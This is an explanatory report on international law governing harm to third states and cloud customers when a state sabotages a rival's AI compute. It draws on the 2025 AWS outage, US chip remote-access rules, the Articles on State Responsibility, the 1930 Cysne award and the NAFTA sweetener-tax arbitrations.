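# Harm to third states and cloud customers when a state sabotages shared AI compute

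## Who depends on shared AI compute, and which rules protect them

Shared AI compute means the chips, servers, power and networks that run artificial intelligence (AI) work for several unrelated customers at once. Companies, universities and governments rent these machines instead of buying their own, and many of them are based outside the country where the data center is located. So a state that sabotages a rival's AI project on rented machines may also cut off a bank or a health ministry in a country with no part in the dispute.

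Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal with serious advocates, would have states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. International law gives third states and cloud customers some protection from such sabotage, but its rules grew out of disputes over ships, rivers and trade. They mainly protect states, and they protect customers mostly through their states.

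### One building, many customers

Shared AI compute usually involves four kinds of party. The owner holds the land and the building. The operator runs the servers and sells time on them; Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is among the largest operators. Tenants are the operator's customers, who share machines or a building with other customers. Each tenant has its own users, who may never have heard of the operator, such as a patient whose hospital keeps its appointments in a rented database. Each party can come from a different country. For example, a Singaporean fund could own a building in Malaysia where an American operator rents chips to a Chinese laboratory and to a Dutch software firm whose customers are German dentists.

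Operators keep tenants' data apart mostly with software. One physical server can run several "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer, and encryption stops one tenant from reading another's disks. A laboratory that trains a large AI model normally rents whole servers, often with thousands of chips that work on a single calculation for weeks, so no other tenant's programs run on its chips. But the laboratory may still share an electricity feed, a cooling plant, the cables out of the building and control software (the programs that start machines, assign network addresses and check passwords) with other tenants. Keeping their data apart does not protect them if a shared system such as cooling fails.

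Cloud operators spread their machines out to guard against accidents. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which an operator divides the world into regions and each region into availability zones. These zones are distinct data centers that back one another up after a local failure such as a fire or a power cut. Customers are responsible for any backups outside the region and pay extra for them.

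Some tenants cannot use a backup abroad even if they can afford one. Christian points out that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often fall under data residency rules, which require them to keep data inside national borders. If the local zones fail together, these tenants have nowhere else they can lawfully keep their data. The tenants least able to escape an outage therefore tend to be public services and banks of the host state, where the data center is. A foreign company that rents there because of the price can leave more easily.

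Armed forces also rent computing power from commercial operators. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that the same data centers handle both military and civilian work, so an attack on one can cause widespread outages in civilian services.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The best public record of how far a single fault can spread through shared machines comes from an accident at AWS. On the night of 19 October 2025, one entry in an address directory went blank, which affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, described by InfoQ (2025) as AWS's most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the accident in unusual detail.

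Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs look up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and AWS software updates this entry automatically. A "Planner" draws up lists of working addresses, and three "Enactors", each in a different availability zone, write the newest list into the directory. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in place.

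That night one Enactor ran very slowly. Meanwhile, a second Enactor wrote a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then reached the DynamoDB entry and, because its check was out of date, overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that list because it was old. This left the entry empty and in a state the software could not repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

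AWS engineers identified the source within an hour and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The original fault lasted less than three hours, but the whole outage lasted about fourteen and a half because other systems had failed in the meantime. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, and those checks needed DynamoDB. When the database came back, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so engineers throttled incoming work and restarted the software piece by piece. New virtual machines then started without working network connections, and an automatic health check wrongly flagged working machines as broken and removed them from service.

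The outage also affected people outside Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not use one common kind of login for their queries in any region, because Redshift relied on a program in Virginia to look up user groups. Some customers had trouble signing in to AWS's management console from other regions. People who phoned companies that use AWS's call center service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging service Signal, whose users have no contract with Amazon, was out for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

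Two groups of customers were less affected. AWS reported that virtual machines already running stayed healthy throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged.

A state that attacks a cloud's control software to stop an AI training run could hurt other customers sooner than its target. A training run already under way on its own machines might continue for hours, while a bank that needed extra servers could not get them. The run would probably stall eventually, because long training runs lose machines to ordinary breakdowns and need replacements. An attack on power or cooling would stop the training run and also cut off everyone else on the same supply.

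The outage is also a reason to doubt promises that sabotage would be precise. AWS ran the three Enactors in separate zones so that no local accident could disable them all, but all three wrote to the same entry. AWS's engineers had built the system and still had no procedure for the failure, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably know the system less well. However, the fault occurred in a general-purpose cloud, and AWS could undo it without replacing hardware. The outage is therefore good evidence of how failures spread through shared software, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a cluster built for a single AI laboratory.

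### When a rival's compute stands abroad

The case described so far has one host state and many foreign tenants. The case is harder when the intended target is also a foreign tenant, and Chinese AI laboratories have often been foreign tenants.

The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

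The Chinese magazine Caijing interviewed data center professionals for an August 2026 article, 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "Risks are rising for Chinese companies that use South-East Asian compute"). They said that many Chinese firms do the heavy computing of training their models abroad and run the finished models at home. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data center capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though Chinese firms are only some of the customers there. A government that fears a rival's next model would want to interrupt its training, which is the stage these firms moved abroad.

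Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is the best-known case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). By early November the company was reportedly looking for chips in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three unnamed people, described other companies hurrying to reserve capacity outside China before Washington could close the gap.

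The United States acted a week later, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips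 in a leading laboratory's cluster.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. Within days, the rule led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

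It is hard to say how much Chinese training will remain abroad, because smaller rentals stay below the threshold and BIS may grant licences. The rule may also change how much tenants share. It adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, which pool resources and balance work across a network, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Thorough separation would expose fewer other customers to sabotage of a Chinese training run, but they would be about as exposed as before if the operator separated only the servers and kept common power and control software.

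The location of shared compute matters legally as well as technically. The acting state is the one that carries out the sabotage, and the responsible state is the one whose earlier breach of international law supposedly justifies it. Every other state is a third state. If the responsible state's laboratory rents chips in Indonesia, sabotaging them there takes place on a third state's soil. UNIDIR raises the same problem in wartime, when the computing behind one side's armed forces may be in neutral states and the other side may feel compelled to strike it there.

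### Rights, interests and excuses

The main statement of the law is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually shortened to the Articles on State Responsibility, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but much of their content counts as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

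Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, so harm alone is not enough. Under Article 42, an injured state may hold the wrongdoer to account if the obligation was owed to that state individually, or if it was owed to a group of states or the international community as a whole and the breach specially affects that state.

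Suppose Norway promises Sweden by treaty that Swedish lorries may cross a certain bridge, and then closes the bridge. Norway has violated Sweden's right, because it owed Sweden the crossing. A Finnish factory that was waiting for parts on those lorries shuts for a month. Finland's loss may well be larger than Sweden's, but Finland has only an interest in the bridge, because Norway promised it nothing about the bridge. If Norway had signed the same treaty with Finland, and Finnish lorries had been in the queue, Finland would have a right as well.

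The same sorting applies to data centers. Suppose an acting state wrecks servers in Malaysia and a Dutch tenant loses a month's business. Malaysia can invoke its territorial sovereignty, but the Netherlands must identify an obligation that the acting state owed to the Netherlands, perhaps under a treaty. Losses to Dutch customers don't create one by themselves. Without such an obligation, the Dutch loss is a collateral effect, meaning harm to an outsider that breaches no obligation towards the outsider's state. If there is one, the Netherlands can take up the company's case through diplomatic protection, a state's claim against another state for injury to its own nationals or companies. Under Article 44, the claim must satisfy the rules on nationality, and where the law requires it, the company must first have tried any effective remedy in the local courts.

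A state that has broken an obligation may still have an excuse, which the Commission calls a "circumstance precluding wrongfulness". Two of these excuses matter most for sabotage short of war.

A countermeasure is a non-forcible, otherwise unlawful act that a state takes against the state responsible for a breach, to make it stop the breach or repair the harm. Article 22 excuses the act only as a measure against the responsible state, a limit that lawyers call relative effect. Under Article 49, the acting state may suspend only obligations that it owes to the responsible state, and only "for the time being". As far as possible, it must do so in a way that lets it resume performance later.

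A state can plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Article 25 sets strict conditions, including that the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation. Because necessity doesn't require that anyone has already done wrong, it is the plea a state would need if it acted against an innocent host state.

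Under Article 27, a state that succeeds with a defence must resume performing its obligation once the excuse no longer applies. The article leaves open whether the state must also compensate for "any material loss". Such compensation would cover less than the reparation a state owes for an unexcused wrongful act, which under Articles 31 and 36 includes moral as well as material damage, and lost profits where the claimant can establish them.

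Under Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure may not affect the ban on the threat or use of force, or obligations that protect fundamental human rights. A missile strike on a data center therefore cannot be a countermeasure. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that ruins hardware counts as a use of force. Self-defence against an armed attack is a separate excuse under Article 21, and in an armed conflict the law of war also applies. UNIDIR reads that law to mean that a data center serving both soldiers and civilians may be a legitimate target.

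A countermeasure must also respond to an earlier breach of international law, and no general treaty forbids a state to train a powerful model. A government that sabotaged a rival's training run only because it feared the result could not justify this as a countermeasure, even against the rival. It would need some other breach, such as an earlier cyberattack or a broken agreement on AI. If the rival has committed one, and the acting state has called on it to stop and offered to negotiate, as Article 52 normally requires, the acting state has its strongest case against the rival. The host state and the other tenants' states can still object that they had no part in the breach.

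## The Cysne award of 1930: a reprisal against one state that hit another

In 1915, Germany sank a Portuguese steamer, the Cysne, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. Germany defended the sinking as a reprisal against Britain. "Reprisal" is the older name for an unlawful act that answers another unlawful act, and at that time it could include force. Portugal objected that it had no part in Britain's breach, and in 1930 arbitrators in Lausanne agreed. They held that Britain's wrongs did not excuse Germany's act against Portugal. The International Law Commission still relies on the award to explain why a countermeasure has only relative effect.

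### Pit props for Newport

In wartime a navy could seize certain cargoes, called contraband, from neutral ships on their way to its enemy. The Declaration of London of 1909 defined absolute contraband as goods used exclusively for war, which a navy could seize whenever they were bound for enemy territory. Conditional contraband, such as fuel, also had peaceful uses, so a navy could seize it only if it was meant for the enemy's government or armed forces. Other goods, including rubber, could never be contraband. The Declaration never came into force as a treaty, but Germany and Portugal accepted it as a statement of existing law, according to the French text of the award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1933).

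Britain departed from these categories first. In the autumn of 1914 it put rubber and some ores on its contraband lists, and France and Russia followed. On 18 April 1915 Germany issued longer lists of its own, expressly in retaliation. It classed pit props, the timbers that hold up the roofs of mine tunnels, as absolute contraband.

The Cysne left Porto on 26 May with pit props for a private firm in Newport, Wales. Two nights later a German submarine stopped it in the English Channel, gave the crew five minutes to leave and sank it with a dynamite charge. The crew drifted in open boats for ten hours before a French trawler found them. In November a Hamburg court that ruled on captures at sea upheld the sinking and awarded no compensation. Its only reason was that pit props bound for an English port were absolute contraband.

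The arbitrators accepted much of Germany's case. They agreed that a submarine could not escort a captured ship to port, so Germany could invoke the exception that sometimes allowed a captor to destroy a neutral vessel. They also agreed that Germany could answer Britain's unlawful additions to the contraband lists with an unlawful addition of its own. But they held that Germany could not apply that addition to neutral ships, because a reprisal is defensible only against the state that provoked it. Nobody accused Portugal of wronging Germany. The arbitrators noted that if Portugal had done so, Germany might have had grounds for reprisals against it too.

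Germany also argued that the pit props were at least conditional contraband. This argument failed too, because the buyer was not a known supplier of the British state and the fleet had no evident use for the timber.

### What Portugal was owed

The shipowners first asked their government to claim 100,000 escudos, or about 315,000 gold marks. The ship, cargo and freight made up little more than a quarter of this, and the rest was general damages. By the arbitration, the claim had grown to 260,000 gold escudos, because ship prices had risen and the owners said they had lost the profits a replacement vessel would have earned.

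The arbitrators allowed the first figure in full and refused the increase. In their view, the wrongful act was the Hamburg court's failure to award compensation in 1915. Germany therefore owed what would have satisfied the owners then, plus 5% interest a year for the delay. With interest and the crew's lost belongings, the total came to 572,000 gold marks.

Germany also objected that insurers had already paid for the ship and cargo. The arbitrators replied that Portugal was the claimant, so they didn't need to decide how the Portuguese owners and insurers would share the money. A state seeking compensation for a cloud outage could use the same argument if the customer and its insurer were both its nationals, but it would have a harder time if the insurer were foreign.

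A second tribunal held that the award fell within the general settlement of Germany's war debts, so Portugal was not entitled to a separate payment (United Nations, *Execution of German-Portuguese Arbitral Award of June 30th 1930*, 1933). The ruling covered all of Portugal's claims from its period of neutrality, about 48.2 million gold marks, of which the Cysne accounted for just over 1%.

### From the award to the Commission's rule

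The arbitrators added that lawful reprisals against one state may sometimes affect the nationals of an innocent state, a qualification that has mattered as much as the ruling itself. They called such harm an indirect and unintentional consequence, which the state taking the reprisal will in practice always try to avoid or limit. A footnote gives the example of a retaliatory act whose victims include neutral nationals living in the area. Germany could not rely on this qualification because it aimed its measures "directly and deliberately" at neutral shipping.

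The Commission's commentary to Article 22, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, quotes both the rule and the qualification. The Commission acknowledges that the award dealt with armed reprisals in wartime, whereas countermeasures must be non-forcible. But it adds that the International Court of Justice applied the same principle to countermeasures in the dispute over Hungary's dam, saying that they must be "directed against" the responsible state.

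The Commission also changed the test for harm to outsiders from the aim of the measure, which the arbitrators had considered, to what the acting state owed the outsider. Under paragraph 4 of the commentary, indirect effects on third parties are compatible with a lawful countermeasure if they "do not involve an independent breach of any obligation" to those parties.

The commentary to Article 49, in the Commission's chapter on *Countermeasures*, then gives two examples. In the first, the injured state suspends the responsible state's transit rights, which disrupts the business of third states. "If they have no individual rights in the matter they cannot complain," the Commission writes. In the second, the injured state suspends a trade agreement, and companies that depended on the trade lose business or even go bankrupt. They cannot complain either. The Commission accepts that such collateral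 effects "cannot be entirely avoided".

These companies are in the position of the Finnish factory at the closed bridge, whose loss gave Finland no claim. (Some foreign investors hold treaty rights of their own, which became an issue in the case of Mexico's sweetener tax.)

The bankrupt company example sometimes applies directly to cloud tenants. Suppose an acting state suspends an agreement under which its engineers maintain the responsible state's data centers. The machines there fail more often, and a Kenyan software firm that rents some of them loses its customers. The firm's loss is a collateral effect unless the acting state owed Kenya an obligation in the matter.

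Sabotage differs from both of the Commission's examples. In those, the acting state withholds something it had promised the responsible state, such as passage or market access, and does not enter anyone else's territory or damage anyone else's property. Code that wrecks servers in Malaysia does damage on Malaysian soil, so Malaysia can invoke its sovereignty. Whether remote access alone breaches sovereignty is disputed, and Operation Glowing Symphony raised that question in practice. But the Commission's examples justify economic sanctions much better than they justify destroying shared servers.

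### Does one breach make the whole measure unlawful?

Suppose the acting state has a sound case for a countermeasure against its rival. Its code stops the rival's training run but also wipes a Kenyan government server, in breach of an obligation owed to Kenya. Kenya has a claim, but it is less clear whether the rival can also complain that the operation no longer qualifies as a countermeasure.

The Commission's texts give some support to both answers. An operation that also breaches an obligation to Kenya seems to exceed Article 49's limit to obligations owed "towards the responsible State". A strict reading of paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 22 supports the same conclusion. Under that paragraph, indirect effects on third parties do not invalidate a countermeasure if they breach no obligation to those parties, so perhaps effects that do breach one invalidate it.

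However, Article 22 excuses an act "if and to the extent that" it is a countermeasure against the responsible state, which suggests that an act can be partly excused. The Commission is more explicit in its commentary to Article 49, where it writes that if a countermeasure breaches an obligation to a third state, its wrongfulness "is not precluded as against the third State". It calls the effect of countermeasures "relative" in that sense.

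In *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*, Nicholas Tsagourias (2015) concludes that breaching a third state's rights does not make a cyber countermeasure illegal from the start. He treats the acting state's relationship with the wrongdoer as separate from its relationship with the third state, so the same operation can be lawful in the first and unlawful in the second.

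Talita Dias takes a similar view in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a 2024 paper for the policy institute Chatham House. She writes that a state taking countermeasures remains responsible if it breaches its obligations to third parties, but she does not treat such a breach as a defence for the original wrongdoer.

Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert study of the law on cyber operations, edited by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, appears stricter. Its Rule 25 prohibits a countermeasure that violates an obligation owed to a third state or another party, and a government lawyer who followed it would advise against the operation. But a prohibition can protect the third state alone, so the rule's wording does not establish that the rival may also complain.

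The Cysne award favours the relative reading. The arbitrators treated Germany's new contraband list as a permissible reprisal against Britain and its allies, but as unlawful when Germany applied it to Portuguese ships. They did not suggest that Portugal's claim gave Britain one too. However, Germany could have applied its list to some ships and not others. A state that disables a cooling plant has no such choice, because the same act stops every machine the plant serves. The award shows that a policy can be lawful towards one state and unlawful towards another, but extending that conclusion to a single act requires further argument.

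That step seems justified. If a breach towards any outsider made the whole operation unlawful, a state that had committed a serious wrong could gain its own claim simply because its servers stood next to Kenya's, and it would have a reason to place them there. The relative reading avoids this and leaves Kenya's claim unchanged.

The relative reading also doesn't leave an acting state free to harm third states. Tsagourias points out that a third state may take countermeasures of its own unless the acting state stops the violation and makes reparation. A government that sabotaged one rival's compute in a data center with tenants from ten countries might become the wrongdoer in several new disputes.

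All this assumes that the rival committed the breach. The Commission warns in its commentary to Article 49 that a state which takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". If the breach never happened, or another state committed it, the acting state has no excuse towards anyone, including the intended target.

### What governments have said

Governments' views matter because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as law. Most of the relevant statements on countermeasures in cyberspace concern the target. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a page from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects national positions. Britain (2018), New Zealand (2020) and Canada (2022) say that a countermeasure must be directed at the responsible state, and Norway (2021) says that it may target only that state. These statements rule out a deliberate attack on a third state, but they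 leave open what follows when an operation directed at the responsible state also breaches an obligation to someone else.

In 2021 Germany warned that because computer networks link so many countries and institutions, cyber countermeasures are especially likely to have "unwanted or even unlawful side effects". On this view, an unintended effect can be unlawful, which is closer to the Commission's test than to the arbitrators' remark about intention. Germany did not say whether an unlawful side effect makes the whole operation unlawful.

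It did conclude that a state may carry out cyber reconnaissance beforehand to assess the risk of side effects, if the reconnaissance itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. This could be awkward in a shared data center, because the systems that reveal which tenants depend on what may belong to the operator or the tenants.

Two other positions leave more room for action against outsiders' machines. Switzerland (2021) considers that a state may in some cases compromise computer systems abroad that were not the source of the original attack, if the aim is to make the responsible state stop. It does not specify whether "abroad" includes third states. Denmark (2023) requires countermeasures to target the responsible state's organs or others who act for it, but does not rule out action against a non-state actor in some circumstances. Brazil (2021) is much more wary of countermeasures in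 general, noting that an attacker can disguise an operation's origin, which raises the risk of a miscalculated response against innocent parties.

According to ComplexDiscovery, 17 NATO members had published their own national positions by early 2026, including Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. Another ten were covered only by a joint declaration that the European Union adopted in November 2024.

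Much of the debate about "third states" in these documents concerns whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures to help an injured one. Delerue, in the Melbourne Journal of International Law, identifies Estonia as the first state to take a public position on this for cyberspace, in 2019. France rejects such countermeasures, while Costa Rica accepts them in some circumstances. But whether a third state may join a dispute has little bearing on what it can claim when another state's countermeasure damages its hospitals.

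### When the acting state sees the harm coming

After the AWS outage of October 2025, no government could plausibly deny knowing that a fault in shared control software might spread to other customers. Can harm still count as "indirect" if the acting state expected it?

The arbitrators' wording suggests that harm can be collateral even when the state expects it. They assumed that a state taking reprisals would try to avoid or limit the harm to innocent nationals, and a state can only try to limit harm that it has some reason to expect. The Commission's examples are clearer. Any trade ministry that suspends an agreement knows that some companies will lose business, and the Commission still counts their losses as collateral.

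In the Cysne case, Germany stopped neutral ships to keep timber from Britain. It had no quarrel with Portugal and presumably gained nothing from a Portuguese shipowner's loss as such. The arbitrators nevertheless counted this against Germany, treating it as a measure directed against the neutrals themselves, even though its ultimate purpose was to put pressure on Britain.

Two examples show how this distinction might apply to sabotage. In the first, a state cuts the power to a rival laboratory's servers, knowing that a Dutch tenant on the same supply will lose power too. The tenant's outage is a side effect, because the plan would work equally well if the tenant were not there. In the second, the state disrupts the Dutch tenant on purpose, hoping that angry customers will push the operator to evict the laboratory. The harm to the tenant is then part of the plan, much as the loss of neutral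 cargoes was part of Germany's. If the state had to breach an obligation to the Netherlands to do this, it could hardly call the breach an indirect effect of a measure against its rival.

The host state's position is harder to classify. Suppose the acting state damages a Malaysian power station because the station supplies the laboratory. The acting state may not want to hurt Malaysia, and may regret the damage, but it is deliberately attacking the station. That looks more like the Cysne case than the case of the bankrupt company.

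Intention matters less under the Commission's test, which depends on whether the acting state breached an obligation to the outsider. Some obligations may depend on what a state intended or how much care it took, but the test has no exception for accidents. Malaysia might therefore have a claim over damage that nobody wanted. The Dutch tenant in the first version might have no claim through its state, even though the acting state was certain the tenant would suffer, because harm that a state fully expects may still breach no obligation.

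Foreseeability matters again when the acting state disputes how much it must pay. Tsagourias thinks reparation should cover the third state's material and moral damage unless that damage was too remote and unforeseeable. Dias argues that if an effect was unforeseeable or too remote, there may be no causal link between the operation and the result, and so perhaps no breach. The third state could then have no claim at all, whereas under Tsagourias's approach it would usually just receive less.

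On both accounts, evidence that the acting state foresaw the harm weakens its defence. Careful reconnaissance of the kind Germany recommends would help a state spare outsiders, but it would also leave a record of what the state knew. For example, a government that mapped a data center's tenants before cutting the power could not later claim that it had not foreseen their outage.

People who only use the tenants' services are in the weakest position. Dias notes that Article 50's protection of fundamental human rights applies even to incidental effects. But human rights treaties generally bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction, and Tsagourias doubts that a purely digital operation gives the acting state enough control over people abroad to bring them within its jurisdiction. Some scholars have proposed a concept of "virtual control" to cover such cases. If courts do not adopt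 it, a patient whose hospital loses its records would normally have to rely on a claim by a state.

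## Mexico's sweetener tax: whether foreign companies hold rights of their own

The bankrupt company in the International Law Commission's example cannot complain about a countermeasure because it has no right of its own, but foreign investors sometimes do have one. In 2002 Mexico began taxing soft drinks sweetened with corn syrup. American-owned syrup producers took Mexico to arbitration, and Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. Three tribunals rejected this defence and ordered Mexico to pay a total of about $169 million before interest, but they disagreed about whether the producers held rights that a dispute between the two governments could not take away.

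### Sugar, syrup and a 20% tax

High fructose corn syrup is a cheap liquid sweetener that competes with sugar in soft drinks. American companies expanded into the Mexican market after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States took effect in 1994. Mexican bottlers began switching from cane sugar to corn syrup just as Mexico's sugar industry was struggling to sell its surplus in the United States. Mexico argued that NAFTA let the whole surplus in duty-free. The United States relied on a 1993 side letter that capped the duty-free amount at 250,000 tons a year, but Mexico disputed the letter's validity. Mexico also accused the United States of blocking the NAFTA panel that should have settled the question, by refusing to appoint members.

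From January 2002, Mexico charged a 20% tax on drinks that contained any sweetener other than cane sugar. Bottlers went back to sugar, and one sweetener producer, Corn Products International, had to close a plant. Mexico repealed the tax from January 2007, after losing a World Trade Organization case over it.

By then three groups of producers had brought claims under NAFTA's Chapter 11, which let an investor from one member country take another member to arbitration without going through its own government. (NAFTA's successor, in force since 2020, keeps this route only between the United States and Mexico, in a narrower form.) The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, administered all three cases, but each had its own arbitrators.

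### Three tribunals reject the defence

The first award, ICSID's *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007), contains the most detailed analysis of the tax's purpose. The arbitrators had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA's trade rules, so they tested the other conditions for a countermeasure. They found that Mexico had wanted to protect its sugar industry, not to make the United States comply with NAFTA. The tax law did not mention the American sugar restrictions, and the debates in Mexico's Congress barely did. Mexico's Supreme Court had concluded in 2002 that the tax was meant to protect the industry. The arbitrators also found the tax disproportionate, because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States without breaching its promises about investors. They awarded Archer Daniels Midland and its partner Tate & Lyle $33.5 million.

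The arbitrators accepted that a measure might have two purposes, but they expected substantial evidence, from the time Mexico adopted the tax, that Mexico wanted to change American conduct. A government that sabotaged an AI laboratory could have the same trouble proving its purpose. Covert operations leave few public statements about their purpose, and a state with its own AI companies has an obvious commercial reason to slow a foreign competitor.

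In ICSID's *Corn Products International, Inc. v. The United Mexican States* (2008), a second tribunal rejected the defence without deciding whether the tax met those conditions. It held that the company had its own rights under Chapter 11 and so, although American, was a third party to the dispute between the governments. A countermeasure against the United States therefore could not excuse a violation of the company's rights.

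Mexico also argued that it need only show a genuine belief that it had a reasonable case against the United States, but the tribunal required an actual breach. The countermeasures argument also hurt Mexico on another question in the case, whether it had broken NAFTA's ban on treating American investors worse than Mexican ones in like circumstances. The tribunal took the argument as an admission that Mexico had targeted the syrup producers partly because of their links to the United States.

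Corn Products International claimed $325 million (UNCTAD, *Corn Products v. Mexico*) and received $58.4 million (Whitsitt, 2009, *Claim by Corn Products International results in a sour result for Mexico*). The award covered lost profits in Mexico and some out-of-pocket expenses (FoodIngredientsFirst, *Corn Products Updates NAFTA Proceedings*). Mexico paid in January 2011 under an agreement to end the remaining litigation (World Grain, *Corn Products receives payment related to NAFTA judgment*).

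The third tribunal, in ICSID's *Cargill, Incorporated v. United Mexican States* (2009), also held that a countermeasure against the United States was no defence to an American investor's claim. It awarded $77.3 million, the largest sum under Chapter 11 until then, according to IISD's *Claim by Cargill leads to another loss for Mexico* (2009).

Cargill's award was larger partly because its tribunal counted losses outside Mexico. Cargill made its syrup in the United States and sold it through a Mexican subsidiary. About $41 million of the award was for damage it suffered in the United States, according to *Cargill v Mexico* (2013), an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal. The Archer Daniels tribunal had refused to compensate lost profits on syrup made in the United States. Mexico contested the $41 million in the Canadian courts. It lost in the Court of Appeal for Ontario (*Mexico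 v. Cargill, Incorporated*, 2011), and the Supreme Court of Canada ended its attempts to appeal (*United Mexican States v. Cargill, Incorporated*, 2012).

The same question could arise if a Singaporean company owned a data center in Malaysia through a subsidiary and sold the subsidiary software and management services from Singapore. If the data center shut down, both companies would lose income. Under the Cargill approach, the parent might recover both losses if it had a valid claim, but under the Archer Daniels approach it would recover only what it lost as an investor in Malaysia.

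### Whose rights are they?

Mexico argued that NAFTA was a treaty between states, so it owed its obligations only to the United States and Canada, and an investor merely had a procedure for enforcing its government's rights. The Archer Daniels tribunal agreed, partly because all three NAFTA governments had taken this position in earlier cases. Arthur Rovine, one of its arbitrators, agreed with the result but not this reasoning. He thought that a right to claim damages for a breach implies a right not to suffer the breach.

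The Corn Products tribunal found it "counterintuitive" that a company could sue in its own name and for its own benefit over rights that belonged only to its government. It pointed out that even in diplomatic protection, where a state formally claims for an injury to itself, the rules treat the injured national as the real claimant. For example, the national must normally try the local courts first and must keep its nationality after the injury. An investor under Chapter 11 runs its own case and keeps any money it wins. It can even disagree with its government, as the American company GAMI did when it won a jurisdictional point that the United States had opposed.

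Mexico's best objection was that most countermeasures hurt a state through its companies, so they would lose much of their force if the companies could all claim compensation. An American company would also be better off than the United States itself. The Cargill tribunal accepted that a lawful countermeasure would have defeated the claim if the United States had brought it on Cargill's behalf, but saw nothing absurd in the company being better off. A state can choose among many countermeasures, and by signing a treaty that lets investors claim directly, it may make some of them less useful.

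The companies' reading is more consistent than Mexico's with how investment arbitration works. But the governments wrote the treaty, and their shared view of whom it benefits deserves weight. The Corn Products tribunal answered that the practice Mexico cited showed no agreement that countermeasures are a defence against investors, which is true but rather narrow. None of the three awards binds later tribunals, and other treaties have different wording.

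The disagreement matters mainly for companies from the responsible state, such as American producers in a dispute with the United States, and less for outsiders. If a Japanese producer had owned a plant in Mexico under a similar treaty, Mexico would have owed its obligations either to the producer or to Japan. A countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the state it targets, so Mexico's dispute with the United States would not have been an excuse in either case.

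### The owner of a data center and its tenant

Suppose Japan breaks a trade agreement with Vietnam, and Vietnam responds by cutting the power to a Japanese-owned data center in Hanoi. If the investment treaty between them works like NAFTA, the owner has a good claim under the Corn Products and Cargill awards. Under Archer Daniels, Vietnam could still defeat the claim by proving that the power cut met every condition for a countermeasure. An Australian owner with similar treaty protection would not face that defence under any of the three awards.

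Suppose an Australian software firm rents servers in the building from its office in Sydney. Investment treaties protect only "investments", and NAFTA's definition excluded claims for money that arose solely from cross-border contracts for goods or services. Many tribunals also look for the features listed in *Salini v. Morocco*, a 2001 decision about a road-building contract: a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration, some risk, and a contribution to the host state's development. A firm that pays for servers by the month and can leave at any time has committed very little to Vietnam.

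A laboratory with a five-year lease, its own servers in the building and engineers in Hanoi would have a much better argument. The Cargill tribunal held that business income can count as an investment, particularly when it is tied to a physical asset in the host country. The laboratory's own servers could provide that link, but logging in to someone else's servers probably would not.

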